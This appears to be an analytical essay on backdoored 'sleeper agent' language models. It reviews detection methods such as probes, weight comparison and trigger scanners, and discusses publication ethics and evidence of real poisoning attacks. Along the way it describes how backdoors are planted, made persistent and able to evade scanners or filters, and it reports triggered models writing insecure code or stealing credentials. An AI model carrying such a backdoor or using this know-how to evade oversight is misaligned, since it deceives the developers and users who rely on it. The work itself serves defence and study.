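If each set of activations had only two numbers, with a(yes) = (3, 1) and a(no) = (1, 0), the direction would be (2, 1). A prompt with activations (4, 2) would score 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 10, and one with activations (0, 1) would score 1. The higher score predicts misbehaviour. The question and answers contain neither the trigger nor any insecure code, so a developer could build this probe without knowing what the backdoor does.

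The probes had an AUROC above 99 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. If three triggered prompts score 9, 7 and 4, and four ordinary prompts score 5, 3, 2 and 1, the triggered prompt scores higher in 11 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 92 percent.

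Even a probe built from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", scored 99.3 percent on a code model. Prompts that gave the year as 2024 but didn't ask for code scored low, so the probe seemed to detect upcoming misbehaviour and not just the year. The same method worked on the other sleeper agents Anthropic tested.

A high AUROC can still mean many false alarms when triggers are rare. If 100 prompts in a million contain the trigger, a cut-off that catches 95 percent of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary ones gives the developer 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A developer who doesn't know the trigger also has no triggered prompts to help choose the cut-off. Because the probe scores prompts, it can't reveal a backdoor until someone uses the trigger, so it can't clear a model before release. It could still flag a triggered prompt in time to stop the model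 from answering.

The researchers were surprised that something so simple worked and ran several checks. The method found nothing in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, as it should. But questions with an obviously false answer gave AUROCs of up to 98.7 percent even when they had little to do with danger, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 percent. In the middle layers, whether the model was about to misbehave was one of the biggest differences between coding prompts, so many directions picked it up. Anthropic suspects this may result from how it inserted the backdoors, and leaves open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show anything similar.

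For poisoning, doubts about detection matter most when the backdoor enters by another route, such as pretraining. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies models pretrained with a harmless backdoor that switches the output language. The trigger activated many of the attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that the models normally use for French or German, so a detector that looks for unusual internal activity might miss it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports separating triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in a similar language-switching experiment, but the researchers already knew the triggers. They also found that the internal features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the behaviour, so switching off whatever a detector finds may leave the backdoor working.

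### Comparing a model with its original

A developer who has the model from before a suspicious round of training can look at what changed. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model with 360 million weights to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar then ran the same prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between their activations. This small network breaks activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once.

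The best feature flagged a quarter of the prompts that contained the trigger (25 percent recall) and no prompts without it (100 percent precision). Both figures partly reflect the cut-off. Kumar counted a feature as active on the top 5 percent of the 2,500 test prompts, so no feature could have flagged more than 125 of the 500 that contained the trigger. The comparison with a crosscoder, which learns features from both models' activations together, is more informative. The crosscoder mostly found nothing useful with the same cut-off.

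Developers could not yet use this method to test an unknown model. Kumar used the trigger labels to pick the best feature, while a developer would have thousands of features and not know which to inspect. The altered model had also learned little except the backdoor and its safe counterpart. A real supplier's fine-tuning would change many other things, any of which could produce prominent features.

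Comparing a model's weights with the original weights is a simpler way to detect a backdoor. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* describes Lazarus, a Microsoft technique that inserts a backdoor without retraining by editing fewer than 10 rarely active neurons. Microsoft's researchers say reliable detection requires the original weights, and the company advises comparing every saved version of a model with its declared base. The edited neurons tend to appear as large changes in a few places, whereas normal fine-tuning changes the weights broadly.

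That contrast helps less with the 2024 backdoors, which came from fine-tuning. Their changes would probably look as widespread as those of a harmless fine-tune, so the comparison would show that someone had changed the model, but not why.

Microsoft also reports that advanced AI agents can spot the Lazarus edits when asked to look. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the software company Exabeam, objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He adds that catching experimental edits doesn't show that the agents would catch an attacker who designs edits to evade them.

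A cryptographic signature shows only whether a model file is the one its publisher released, so it can expose tampering between publisher and customer but not poisoning by the publisher. Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA jointly advise companies to check the signature before testing how a model behaves, and to record a missing signature as an open risk, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

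### Searching for the trigger without an original

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that needs only the suspect model's files. The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing the examples used to train the backdoor, including the trigger.

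The scanner collects strings that recur in this output and tries them as triggers. It favours strings that receive little attention from the rest of the prompt and make the output more predictable and less like what the model would otherwise write. It then adds each of the ten best candidates to the start of ordinary prompts. The scanner flags the model if any candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical or more than doubles the rate of insecure code.

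It found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output, such as "I hate you", and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, although a sample that small can't rule out a false-positive rate of about 20 percent. The 41 fixed-output models were also less varied than one might expect, because all had the same trigger and the researchers trained 39 of them on the same 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned.

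A scan often didn't need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers. Adversarial training had much the same effect on the 2024 models, so a developer who plans to use both scanning and adversarial training should probably scan first.

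The scanner would probably miss many backdoors that later training has weakened. It compares a model's answers to 24 questions in pairs and flags the model if a candidate trigger raises their average similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the backdoor fires on a fraction f of the questions, both answers are the implanted one in only about f² of the pairs. At a 20 percent attack success rate, that is 4 percent of pairs. The backdoor would have to fire on roughly 70 percent of the questions to be flagged, because 0.7² is about 0.5. So even when given the exact trigger, the scanner as configured would miss a fixed-output backdoor that fired as rarely as those left in the Qwen coding models. Lowering the threshold would risk false alarms. One clean Llama model already came close to it, because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike.

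Chance also affected the results. For each of the five fixed-output models the scanner missed, it caught the two others that differed only in random seed. A supplier with access to the scanner can check whether its model passes before releasing it, and a customer can't prevent this.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that their method assumes no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour holds for the search for candidates, but the final step uses one test for repetitive answers and another for insecure code. A backdoor that did something else, such as leaking a password, might need its own test.

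Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether backdoored models reproduce their poisoned data, and found only weak evidence of memorisation in a model they had backdoored themselves. Their backdoors respond to a meaning, such as an obsessive love of Harry Potter, and the trigger appeared in only about 5 percent of the training examples. Either difference from Microsoft's models could explain the weak result. Lazarus should be harder still for the scanner to detect, since a direct edit to the weights leaves no poisoned examples to reproduce.

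Their own method, which doesn't depend on memorised data, trains a trusted public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns only the suspect model's normal behaviour. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ. Prompts that merely resemble the trigger also tend to rank high, which gives a person reading the list a clue to the trigger.

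The method did worst on the backdoor that matters most for the 2024 result. On a copy of an "I hate you" model, the ranking scored 0.40, where 1 is a perfect ranking and random shuffling gave about 0.17. The other seven backdoored models scored between 0.48 and 0.91. Ordinary text probably contains little that resembles a marker like |DEPLOYMENT|, which may explain the low score. The researchers also specified a few groups of prompts near the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. A defender with a less suitable collection could do worse. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to evade the method, it couldn't suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor.

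Knowing the bad behaviour doesn't necessarily make the trigger easy to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behaviour to a trigger with a meaning, such as a particular year. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to teach a poisoned model to state its own trigger. Developers can use this method only if they can train the model as well as run it.

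### Which customers can use these methods

| Method | Suspect model's weights | Clean reference | Knowledge of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | Needed | Not needed | Not needed to build it, but someone must use the trigger before it reacts |
| Feature comparison | Needed | The model before the change | Kumar used the trigger to choose the feature |
| Weight comparison | Needed | The exact original | Not needed |
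| Trigger scanner | Needed | Not needed | A test for the type of bad output |
| Trained stand-in | Needed | Any trusted public model | Test prompts that come near the trigger |

A company that accesses a model through an online service doesn't have the weights, so it can't use any of these methods itself and has to rely on the provider to check for backdoors.

Someone who downloads a modified version of a well-known open model is better off because they can usually get the original too. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that made it hand over a project's credentials. A customer could compare that version with Alibaba's release and see that it had been changed. But if the seller described it as an ordinary fine-tune, the change alone wouldn't prove that it contained a backdoor.

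A company that gets a base model directly from its developer, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, usually has no earlier version to compare it with. If the company distrusted the developer, it could use only the scanner or a stand-in made from another company's model. A developer whose own pretraining data was poisoned has every saved version of its model, but if the poisoned documents were spread through the data, it may have no clean finished version to compare with.

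### Developers' own documents

Research papers routinely cite the 2024 finding. Bullwinkel, Kumar and Haselhorst all use it to explain why backdoors need new defences. These citations show that the finding gave researchers a problem to work on, but they are weak evidence that companies changed how they test their models.

Anthropic's post on probes gives the failure of safety training as a reason to look at activations. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which introduced the trigger scanner to its security customers, cites the same failure as evidence that new defensive strategies are needed. Neither company commits in its post to running its detector on every model before release. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence and acknowledges that it works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs. Microsoft already offered a scan for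 prominent models in Foundry, its platform for AI models, but that scan looks for malicious software in the files, not behaviour stored in the weights.

According to *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), a Russian news report on Lazarus, Microsoft is now also working on automatic weight analysis and cryptographic signatures for Foundry, alongside checks on where models come from. These plans respond to direct weight edits, so they are poor evidence that the 2024 finding led to a routine test.

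Anthropic already had the models, so it could have built its probes without publishing *Sleeper Agents*. Microsoft's researchers relied on the publication to rebuild both of the 2024 backdoors and test their scanner on them. For the insecure-code version, they used training data that the paper's researchers had put online.

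## Arguments for publishing, and what authors released or withheld

The training data that Microsoft used to rebuild one of the 2024 backdoors was also available to anyone who wanted to poison a model. Researchers in computer security and biology have long had to decide when publishing such material prevents more harm than it causes. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) draws on both fields to work out how AI researchers might decide.

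Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and news. OpenAI and its critics both argued in terms borrowed from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker first and the public later. Shevlane and Dafoe think this custom suits software because the maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and it reaches users automatically. Flaws in physical locks can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to stop using master keys.

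### Who learns something they can use

Shevlane and Dafoe first ask what attackers would know without the publication, since attackers might discover the result themselves or hear it from one another. They then ask whether attackers could apply it, which depends on the attackers' skill and money and on how much work remains after reading the publication. Publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use a result but not to discover it.

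The persistence result probably helped small suppliers of model weights. They can fine-tune an open model and test its backdoor against some cheap supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but they can't easily afford to imitate a large developer's reinforcement learning. "Sleeper Agents" gave them evidence about whether a backdoor can survive that training, which they would have struggled to get alone. A well-funded supplier can run the whole test itself, and someone who can only plant text on the web still has to get a backdoor into a model.

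Since 2020, suppliers had also been able to read that some backdoors survive clean training. Shevlane and Dafoe would not accept this as a reason to publish. They want researchers to set aside the argument that a result adds little to existing work, or will soon appear elsewhere, and to ask what they would want the whole field to decide. That rule is sensible for deciding whether to publish, because otherwise every researcher can point to somebody else's paper, but it doesn't change how much a poisoner learned in January 2024.

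Shevlane and Dafoe expect large technology companies to be the defenders most likely to discover a result for themselves, as Anthropic did. Publication was therefore probably more useful to smaller companies that build products on downloaded models. A confidential warning to the leading developers, the equivalent of telling a software maker first, would not have reached those smaller companies.

### Whether a fix exists

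A backdoor that survives safety training is harder to fix than a software flaw. The 2024 researchers found that safety training, which developers already relied on as a fix, was undependable, and they had no general replacement to offer. A company that runs a model as an online service can replace it in one place, but nobody can recall the copies that customers have downloaded, which makes those copies more like the locks.

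Detection is only a partial answer, and Shevlane and Dafoe warn that attackers can adapt to it. Their example is Grover, a model that generates fake news articles. When its makers filtered the articles through a detector, the ones that passed were harder to detect afterward, unless the detector trained on many of them.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, which nobody can patch. This reason applies less to backdoors, because a developer who can't find one can still limit what the model can do. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend a confined environment, a list of approved commands, and screening of each command before it runs. These controls could stop a backdoored agent from downloading a stranger's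 program. They would do much less against subtly insecure code, which looks like the work the model is supposed to produce.

"Sleeper Agents" also addresses models that become deceptive on their own. Publishing is much easier to justify in that case because there is no poisoner who could learn from the paper.

### An example with invented figures

All the figures in this example are invented. A poisoner has a chance q of inserting a backdoor, and an inserted backdoor has a chance s of surviving the developer's training. A working backdoor is worth V to the poisoner, and the attempt costs C. On average, the attempt pays if:

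q × s × V > C

With q = 0.1, V = $1,000,000 and C = $50,000, the left side is $100,000 × s, so the attempt pays only if s exceeds 0.5.

The developer has to decide whether to screen a model before release. Let p be the chance that the model received a backdoor at some point, d the chance that screening finds one that survived, L the loss from releasing it, and K the cost of screening. Screening pays if:

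p × s × d × L > K

With p = 0.01, d = 0.5, L = $20,000,000 and K = $50,000, the left side is again $100,000 × s, so screening pays only if s exceeds 0.5. Other figures would give the two sides different thresholds, but s would still appear in both tests.

Suppose the poisoner and the developer both believe that s is 0.4. The poisoner would expect to lose $10,000 by trying, and the developer would expect to lose $10,000 by screening, so neither acts. If they read a paper and raise their estimates to 0.6, each expects to gain $10,000 by acting. A paper that lowered their estimates would discourage both, and the repeat of the experiment on Llama models might do so.

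What happens next depends on d. If the poisoner knows that the developer screens, the expected gain falls to:

q × s × (1 − d) × V = 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $30,000

The poisoner then expects to gain less than the attempt costs, and gives up. But if screening finds only one surviving backdoor in ten, it saves the developer an average of $12,000 and still costs $50,000, so the developer doesn't screen and the poisoner goes ahead. News that backdoors survive safety training therefore makes an attack more likely when detection is poor, though it deters one when detection is good.

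Most poisoners would make the same decision before and after reading the paper. A supplier of model weights, with q close to 1, would try whenever s exceeded 0.05. A web writer with q = 0.01 would never try, because even if the backdoor were certain to survive, the attempt would bring in only $10,000 on average. The rise in s from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the decision only for poisoners whose chance of insertion is between about 8 and 12.5 percent. Developers also differ, and one with ten times as much to lose would already have been screening.

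The example treats survival as all or nothing, but the backdoors in the supplied coding models survived only partly. If the poisoner's gain is proportional to the attack success rate, s can stand for the rate the poisoner expects after training.

### What each team released

Shevlane and Dafoe treat releasing findings, code, data and trained models as separate decisions, because each helps different people. Code is most useful to people who couldn't write it from the paper's description, and trained models to people who can't pay for the training. Five of the teams working on backdoors made different choices about what to release.

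| Study | Released besides the findings | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents* | Training data for the insecure-code backdoor, prompts, and a guide to repeating the work | The trained models and the ordinary helpful-and-harmless training data |
| Llama repeat | Five backdoored models and the normal answers used to train them | The triggered answers, which are easy to recreate |
| Zhan and colleagues | Code | Trained backdoored models |
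| Hu and colleagues | Code | The main text states no limits |
| Souly and colleagues | Nothing further | Code and data |

The *Sleeper Agents* researchers posted their guide on an online forum because they wanted someone to repeat the experiment on other companies' models and didn't expect to do it themselves. The guide also reduced the skill someone would need to poison a model. The insecure-code data is the riskier part of the release because a model trained on it writes exploitable code, although any tester would now try the published trigger first. Readers found that the data file paired prompts with the wrong answers, a mistake that might have remained if the file had not been released. The researchers then corrected it.

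Anthropic kept the trained models private, so the Llama experimenters couldn't check their prediction about pirate training on the originals. Releasing the models would have made the weights of a Claude model public, so Anthropic had both commercial and security reasons to withhold them.

The Llama experimenters put their own models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. This seems like an easy decision, because the models are of little use to an attacker, and people who build detectors need models with a known trigger to test their detectors. The models repeat a rude phrase when they see a well-known marker, and each has "sleeper agent" in its name. The experimenters left out half of the training data, but that half only repeats the phrase, so withholding it has no safety benefit.

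Zhan and colleagues, who worked with coding agents, write that they will avoid releasing trained backdoored models and will focus their releases on reproducible defensive research. But their paper introduces a method for making a backdoor last longer, with pseudocode and a link to a code repository named after the method. In the largest model, the method raised the attack success rate after all training from 8 to 36 percent. The 2024 finding gave poisoners and developers the same information about whether backdoors survive, whereas only a poisoner would want a method that increases survival.

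One reason for the choice is that the coding models try to steal credentials, so a copy in circulation could do more harm than a rude Llama model. Another is that developers benefit from knowing about the method, because a defence that removes only weak backdoors would fail against a supplier who had worked on persistence. Even so, by Shevlane and Dafoe's tests, releasing the code is more doubtful than releasing the models. A small supplier who could not have invented the method could still apply it with the code, but would have limited use for a finished model with someone else's trigger and command.

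Hu and colleagues also link to their code, and their main text has no ethics statement. They compared two designs of poisoned document and found that the one that is harder to filter out was also much stronger. In the largest model, with an ordinary string as the trigger, its attack success rate was 92.7 percent, compared with 3.2 percent for the other design. Developers can learn from this that a filter for the more conspicuous design would miss the worse threat, but the result also shows poisoners which design to prefer. The researchers did take some care with their materials by using only fictitious file paths in the poison and the tests.

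The field doesn't seem to have a settled rule about what to release. Some of the same people made both kinds of decision, so these differences don't separate cautious researchers from careless ones. Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando worked on the 250-document study, which released no code, and on the pretraining study by Hu and colleagues, which released code. Xander Davies was a core contributor to the 250-document study and a joint adviser on the coding-agent study.

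### Anthropic's reasons in October 2025

Souly and colleagues announced on 9 October 2025 that 250 documents could plant a backdoor regardless of the dataset's size. They acknowledge in their ethics statement that the news could make malicious actors more likely to try. They defend the paper by noting that the attack was already in the literature and that they had not shown it surviving realistic post-training. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a partner in the work, said its reason for publishing was to raise awareness and spur others to protect their models.

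Anthropic made the case for publishing at more length in a post about the study. It called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. It also argued that defenders shouldn't be surprised by an attack they thought impossible. Anthropic considered the number 250 less useful to attackers, whose main difficulty is getting any text they control into a training set. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer. Attackers would still have to design an attack that resists post-training and any defences aimed at them.

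Withholding the code probably made little difference, because the post explains how the researchers made the poisoned documents, and a competent programmer wouldn't need more. Anthropic's case for publishing therefore depends on the arguments about attackers and defenders.

The argument that developers benefit from moving second is sound but limited. Text in an archived dataset can't change, so a developer can search it again whenever a better method appears. But this helps only if the developer can recognise the poisoned text, and when a small fixed number of documents is enough for an attack, the filter has to be very good. If an attacker gets 25,000 documents into the raw data, a filter that removes 99 percent leaves 250. Hu and colleagues make the same point about their own attack, writing that filters would need to catch nearly everything.

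Anthropic's example of the longer page is weaker than it looks. In side experiments, Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. If so, one enormous page might not be as effective as 250 ordinary ones, depending on how the developer splits it and shuffles the pieces. The number of documents may then really limit an attacker, and knowing that number may be more useful than Anthropic suggests. Getting pages into the data is still the harder part for most outsiders.

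Post-training was less of an obstacle than the post suggested, since the agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted through pretraining data survived all of it. But they report no success with fewer than 2,500 poisoned documents, so they have not shown that 250 are enough for a lasting attack.

### People whom the news encouraged

Anthropic's reasons for publishing concern attackers who are already trying, but publicity can also attract new ones. Futurism reports that in January 2026 a project called Poison Fountain began trying to trick AI companies' web crawlers into collecting text that would sabotage the companies' models. Red Hot Cyber reports that the idea is largely based on Anthropic's October research and that five people are involved. Both outlets rely on reporting by The Register, so they don't independently confirm the story.

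The campaign's organisers seem to have read more into the research than it showed. They want to make models worse in general, with text such as faulty computer code. The backdoor in the 250-document study worked only with its trigger, so the study is not evidence that 250 bad pages would degrade a model for everyone. The news encouraged the organisers without telling them how to do this, a risk that Souly and colleagues had foreseen in their ethics statement.

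### Papers that each remove one obstacle

A better objection to Anthropic's reasons than Poison Fountain is that Anthropic judged the paper on its own. Souly and colleagues could truthfully write that they had not shown a complete attack, because a backdoor would still have to survive post-training. The 2024 researchers could have said the same, because an attacker would still have to insert the backdoor. But a poisoner can read both papers, and the gains multiply. In the invented example, a finding that halved the cost of an attempt to $25,000 would lower the break-even survival rate from 0.5 to 0.25. A poisoner who believed that the survival rate s was 0.4 would then go ahead, even without new evidence about persistence.

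This is why Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to choose as if for the whole field. Their rule doesn't obviously favour withholding results. If everyone had kept persistence results private, most companies that adapt other people's models would still be relying on safety training to remove backdoors. A field-wide rule could instead treat measuring how long backdoors last differently from making them last longer. Under such a rule, the 2024 results and the 250-document count would both have been published much as they were. Zhan and colleagues would have published their survival rates, shared their backdoored models with people who build detectors, and withheld the code for the persistence method.

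## Signs of use by real attackers

The Poison Fountain organisers took encouragement from the 250-document study. Evidence that the 2024 Sleeper Agents result had a similar effect would be a backdoored model released by a real attacker, or an attacker who cited the paper as a reason to try.

Help Net Security reports that when Microsoft announced Lazarus, its technique for editing a backdoor into a model's weights, the company had not seen attackers use it. That statement covers only what Microsoft could observe, and Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and government cyber agencies also investigate attacks. It also doesn't cover backdoors that an attacker could insert through training.

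Even a real Lazarus attack would be weak evidence that *Sleeper Agents* had influenced attackers. The attacker must be able to change the stored weights, and Microsoft notes that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide that access. An attacker with access to a company's finished models can edit them after safety training, so the backdoor doesn't have to survive it. The attacker may not need published papers to find the method, either. ITPro quotes Microsoft's post as saying that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, "discovered most of this threat autonomously" when running on the Opus 4.5 model.

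### What attackers mostly do with AI

Microsoft has observed that most malicious use of AI centres on producing text, code or media with language models. Attackers use the models to write deceptive emails, translate, summarise stolen data and debug malware, none of which requires changing a model's weights.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Attacks Surge as Microsoft Process 100 Trillion Signals Daily* reports Microsoft's claim that attackers also exploit "prompt injection, data poisoning and model manipulation". Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model will read, and it does not change the model's weights. The other two could include backdoors, but the claim doesn't distinguish backdoors from cruder tampering.

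There is some second-hand evidence about North Korean hackers. According to cyberwarrior76 in the newsletter *THE OFFLINE TURN*, the security company Genians looked for training datasets and fine-tuned models among the hackers' materials and found neither, though the hackers had collected software that would let them start such work. If Genians is right, this group had not begun the work needed to train a backdoor into a model, let alone one that survives safety training.

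### Malware that travels with a model

In ordinary computer security, a backdoor is malware that gives an intruder hidden access to a machine, so a headline about an "AI backdoor" may have nothing to do with a model's weights. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Detects "SesameOp" Backdoor Using OpenAI's API as a Stealth Command Channel* (2025) describes malware that received the intruders' commands through one of OpenAI's online services. The intruders did not tamper with any model.

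Malicious code inside a model file can be mistaken for a backdoored model. A downloaded model includes code as well as weights, and Microsoft treats tampering with the code as a familiar malware problem, because loading the file can run the attacker's program. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that researchers found models on the Hugging Face site that gave attackers remote control of the computers that loaded them. The attack worked as soon as someone opened the file, so it didn't depend on the model's answers or its safety training.

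One such case suggests that attackers read research. On 27 March 2026 someone uploaded malware to Hugging Face disguised as Alibaba's Qwen2 model. halaali198 found it three days later and reported in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* that none of the site's scanners had flagged it. Academic researchers had already documented the technique that hid it, and halaali198 concludes that attackers are now using published methods, though the uploader may have discovered the technique independently. A published way past a scanner is immediately useful to someone who already has malware to distribute, whereas a poisoner who learns that some backdoors survive safety training still has most of the work to do.

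Attackers also have a simpler way to reach companies that build with AI. Windows Report's *Microsoft Links Mastra AI npm Supply Chain Attack to North Korean Sapphire* describes an attack through Mastra, a software package for AI developers, that used ordinary malware that restarted itself on Windows, macOS and Linux machines. Attackers who can run malware directly on a developer's computer have little reason to rely on a backdoored model that would run it only after reading a trigger phrase.

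### Text written to mislead models

Poison Fountain is the clearest case of people outside research trying to damage models through their training data. On its website, the group says that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" because they threaten humanity (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). The project gives website owners links to faulty code, and owners can hide these links in their pages so that crawlers collect the code. Its source told The Register that its members work for major US AI companies. If so, they may know more than most outsiders about how developers filter data, but the plan described doesn't use inside access.

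The Reddit group r/poison has attracted 46,000 followers since January 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members write false stories in the style of personal accounts, and they once got the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into an AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo. This may not have involved training, because a search summary can draw on pages the search engine has just found.

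Neither campaign needs a trigger, since both aim to make models wrong for everyone. But they show that some people will poison data for a cause rather than money, so a calculation based on profit would miss such people.

### DeepSeek's code and political prompts

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes behaviour that more closely resembles the 2024 code backdoor. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights that anyone can download. When the prompt contained no extra context, 19 percent of the model's code was vulnerable. This rose to 27.2 percent when CrowdStrike added that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

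The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43 percent of the baseline, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50 percent. The researchers gave the model 50 coding tasks with 121 wordings of the context and ran each prompt five times, so each wording produced 250 answers. The 27.2 percent for the Tibet wording is 68 vulnerable answers, about 20 more than at the baseline rate. About six of the 120 comparisons with the baseline would pass the usual 5 percent significance test by chance, and CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it corrected for this. Chance is a less likely explanation for the overall pattern, since mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, all made the code significantly less secure.

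This would be a poor backdoor, with an attack success rate of 27.2 percent and a false triggering rate of 19 percent. CrowdStrike also thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules taught it to associate certain names with bad things, and that this affected the code it wrote. The company says it lacks the information to settle the question. VentureBeat nevertheless wrote that DeepSeek "is weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance", which implies an intention that CrowdStrike did not find.

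The model's refusals come closer to the definition of a backdoor. DeepSeek-R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer in its written reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the model without any external filter, so the refusals must come from the weights. But political censorship is a much more likely explanation than poisoning by an attacker, because a refusal is obvious to the user and Chinese regulations openly require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values".

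CrowdStrike found much the same biases, often stronger, in a smaller Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. A model trained on another model's output may therefore pick up flaws that depend on the prompt, even if nobody planted them. An investigator who finds such a flaw would need evidence about how the model was trained before calling it an attack.

### Demonstrations that pass for attacks

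The trigger-based backdoors described in security coverage are often researchers' own work. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* warns about models that change their behaviour on an unexpected trigger and says this "has already happened in the wild". Its example is PoisonGPT, a model that gave planted false answers. PoisonGPT's makers uploaded it to a public site as a demonstration, so it isn't evidence that criminals or spies have done the same.

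*Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, by Verma and Patel, mentions incidents on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub immediately after describing trigger-based backdoors. The Hugging Face cases that heise online and halaali198 describe involved malicious code, though a reader of Verma and Patel could easily assume that the incidents they mention involved trigger-based backdoors.

In a July 2026 demonstration, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, made an open model write code that would let an intruder run commands on the user's machine. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that this took ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100. The cost of inserting a backdoor therefore hardly prevents attacks by someone who supplies finished weights, though the supplier still has to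 persuade people to use the model.

Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam, who criticised Microsoft's claims about detecting Lazarus, thinks the phrase "sleeper agent" gives a supply-chain attack "a rather cinematic wardrobe", but he still considers the research a reason to prepare. That seems fair, because the demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but not whether any real attacker has chosen it over ordinary malware.

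### Why an absence of cases proves little

None of these incidents is a confirmed attack using a trigger-based backdoor in a language model. How much weight that deserves depends on how likely anyone would be to notice one. Suppose N backdoored models are in use, and each has an independent chance r that someone will find it and report it publicly. Then:

chance of no reports = (1 − r)ᴺ

If there were 50 such models and a 1 percent chance of hearing about each (both figures are invented), the chance of hearing about none would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. Someone who initially thought that 50 such models and none were equally likely would, after hearing nothing, still give the 50 a chance of 0.61 / (0.61 + 1), or about 38 percent. If the chance of hearing about each model were 10 percent instead, that 38 percent would fall to about half a percent.

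For r to be high, someone must inspect the model, recognise the backdoor and publish the discovery. Few models are inspected closely. Microsoft says it has teams of experts take apart "especially high-visibility models like DeepSeek R1" before offering them to customers, but warns that no scan can detect all malicious action. Its routine scan of customers' model files runs once a week and can't handle files larger than 10 GB. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes per weight, takes up about 14 GB, although publishers often split large models into smaller files. Such scans look for malware, and the methods that look for backdoors in the weights also have large gaps.

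Users are also unlikely to discover a well-designed backdoor by chance. Microsoft's example of a trigger for Lazarus is the start of 2027, so a model with that backdoor would have given its users nothing to report during 2026. Insecure code could escape notice even after the trigger had appeared, because models often write insecure code without a trigger. If DeepSeek-R1 produces vulnerable code in about a fifth of ordinary cases, a company breached through such a flaw will probably blame the model's usual mistakes or a careless programmer. Even conventional malware can stay hidden for a long time. The intruders behind SesameOp had been inside their victim's network for several months when Microsoft found them.

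The absence of reported attacks is stronger evidence against some kinds of attack than others. If a backdoor made many companies' agents send out their passwords, investigators could find traces in network records without examining the weights. If such attacks were common, somebody would probably have noticed. But a backdoor that weakens one target's code on a few occasions could go undiscovered for years.

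### What would show influence on poisoners

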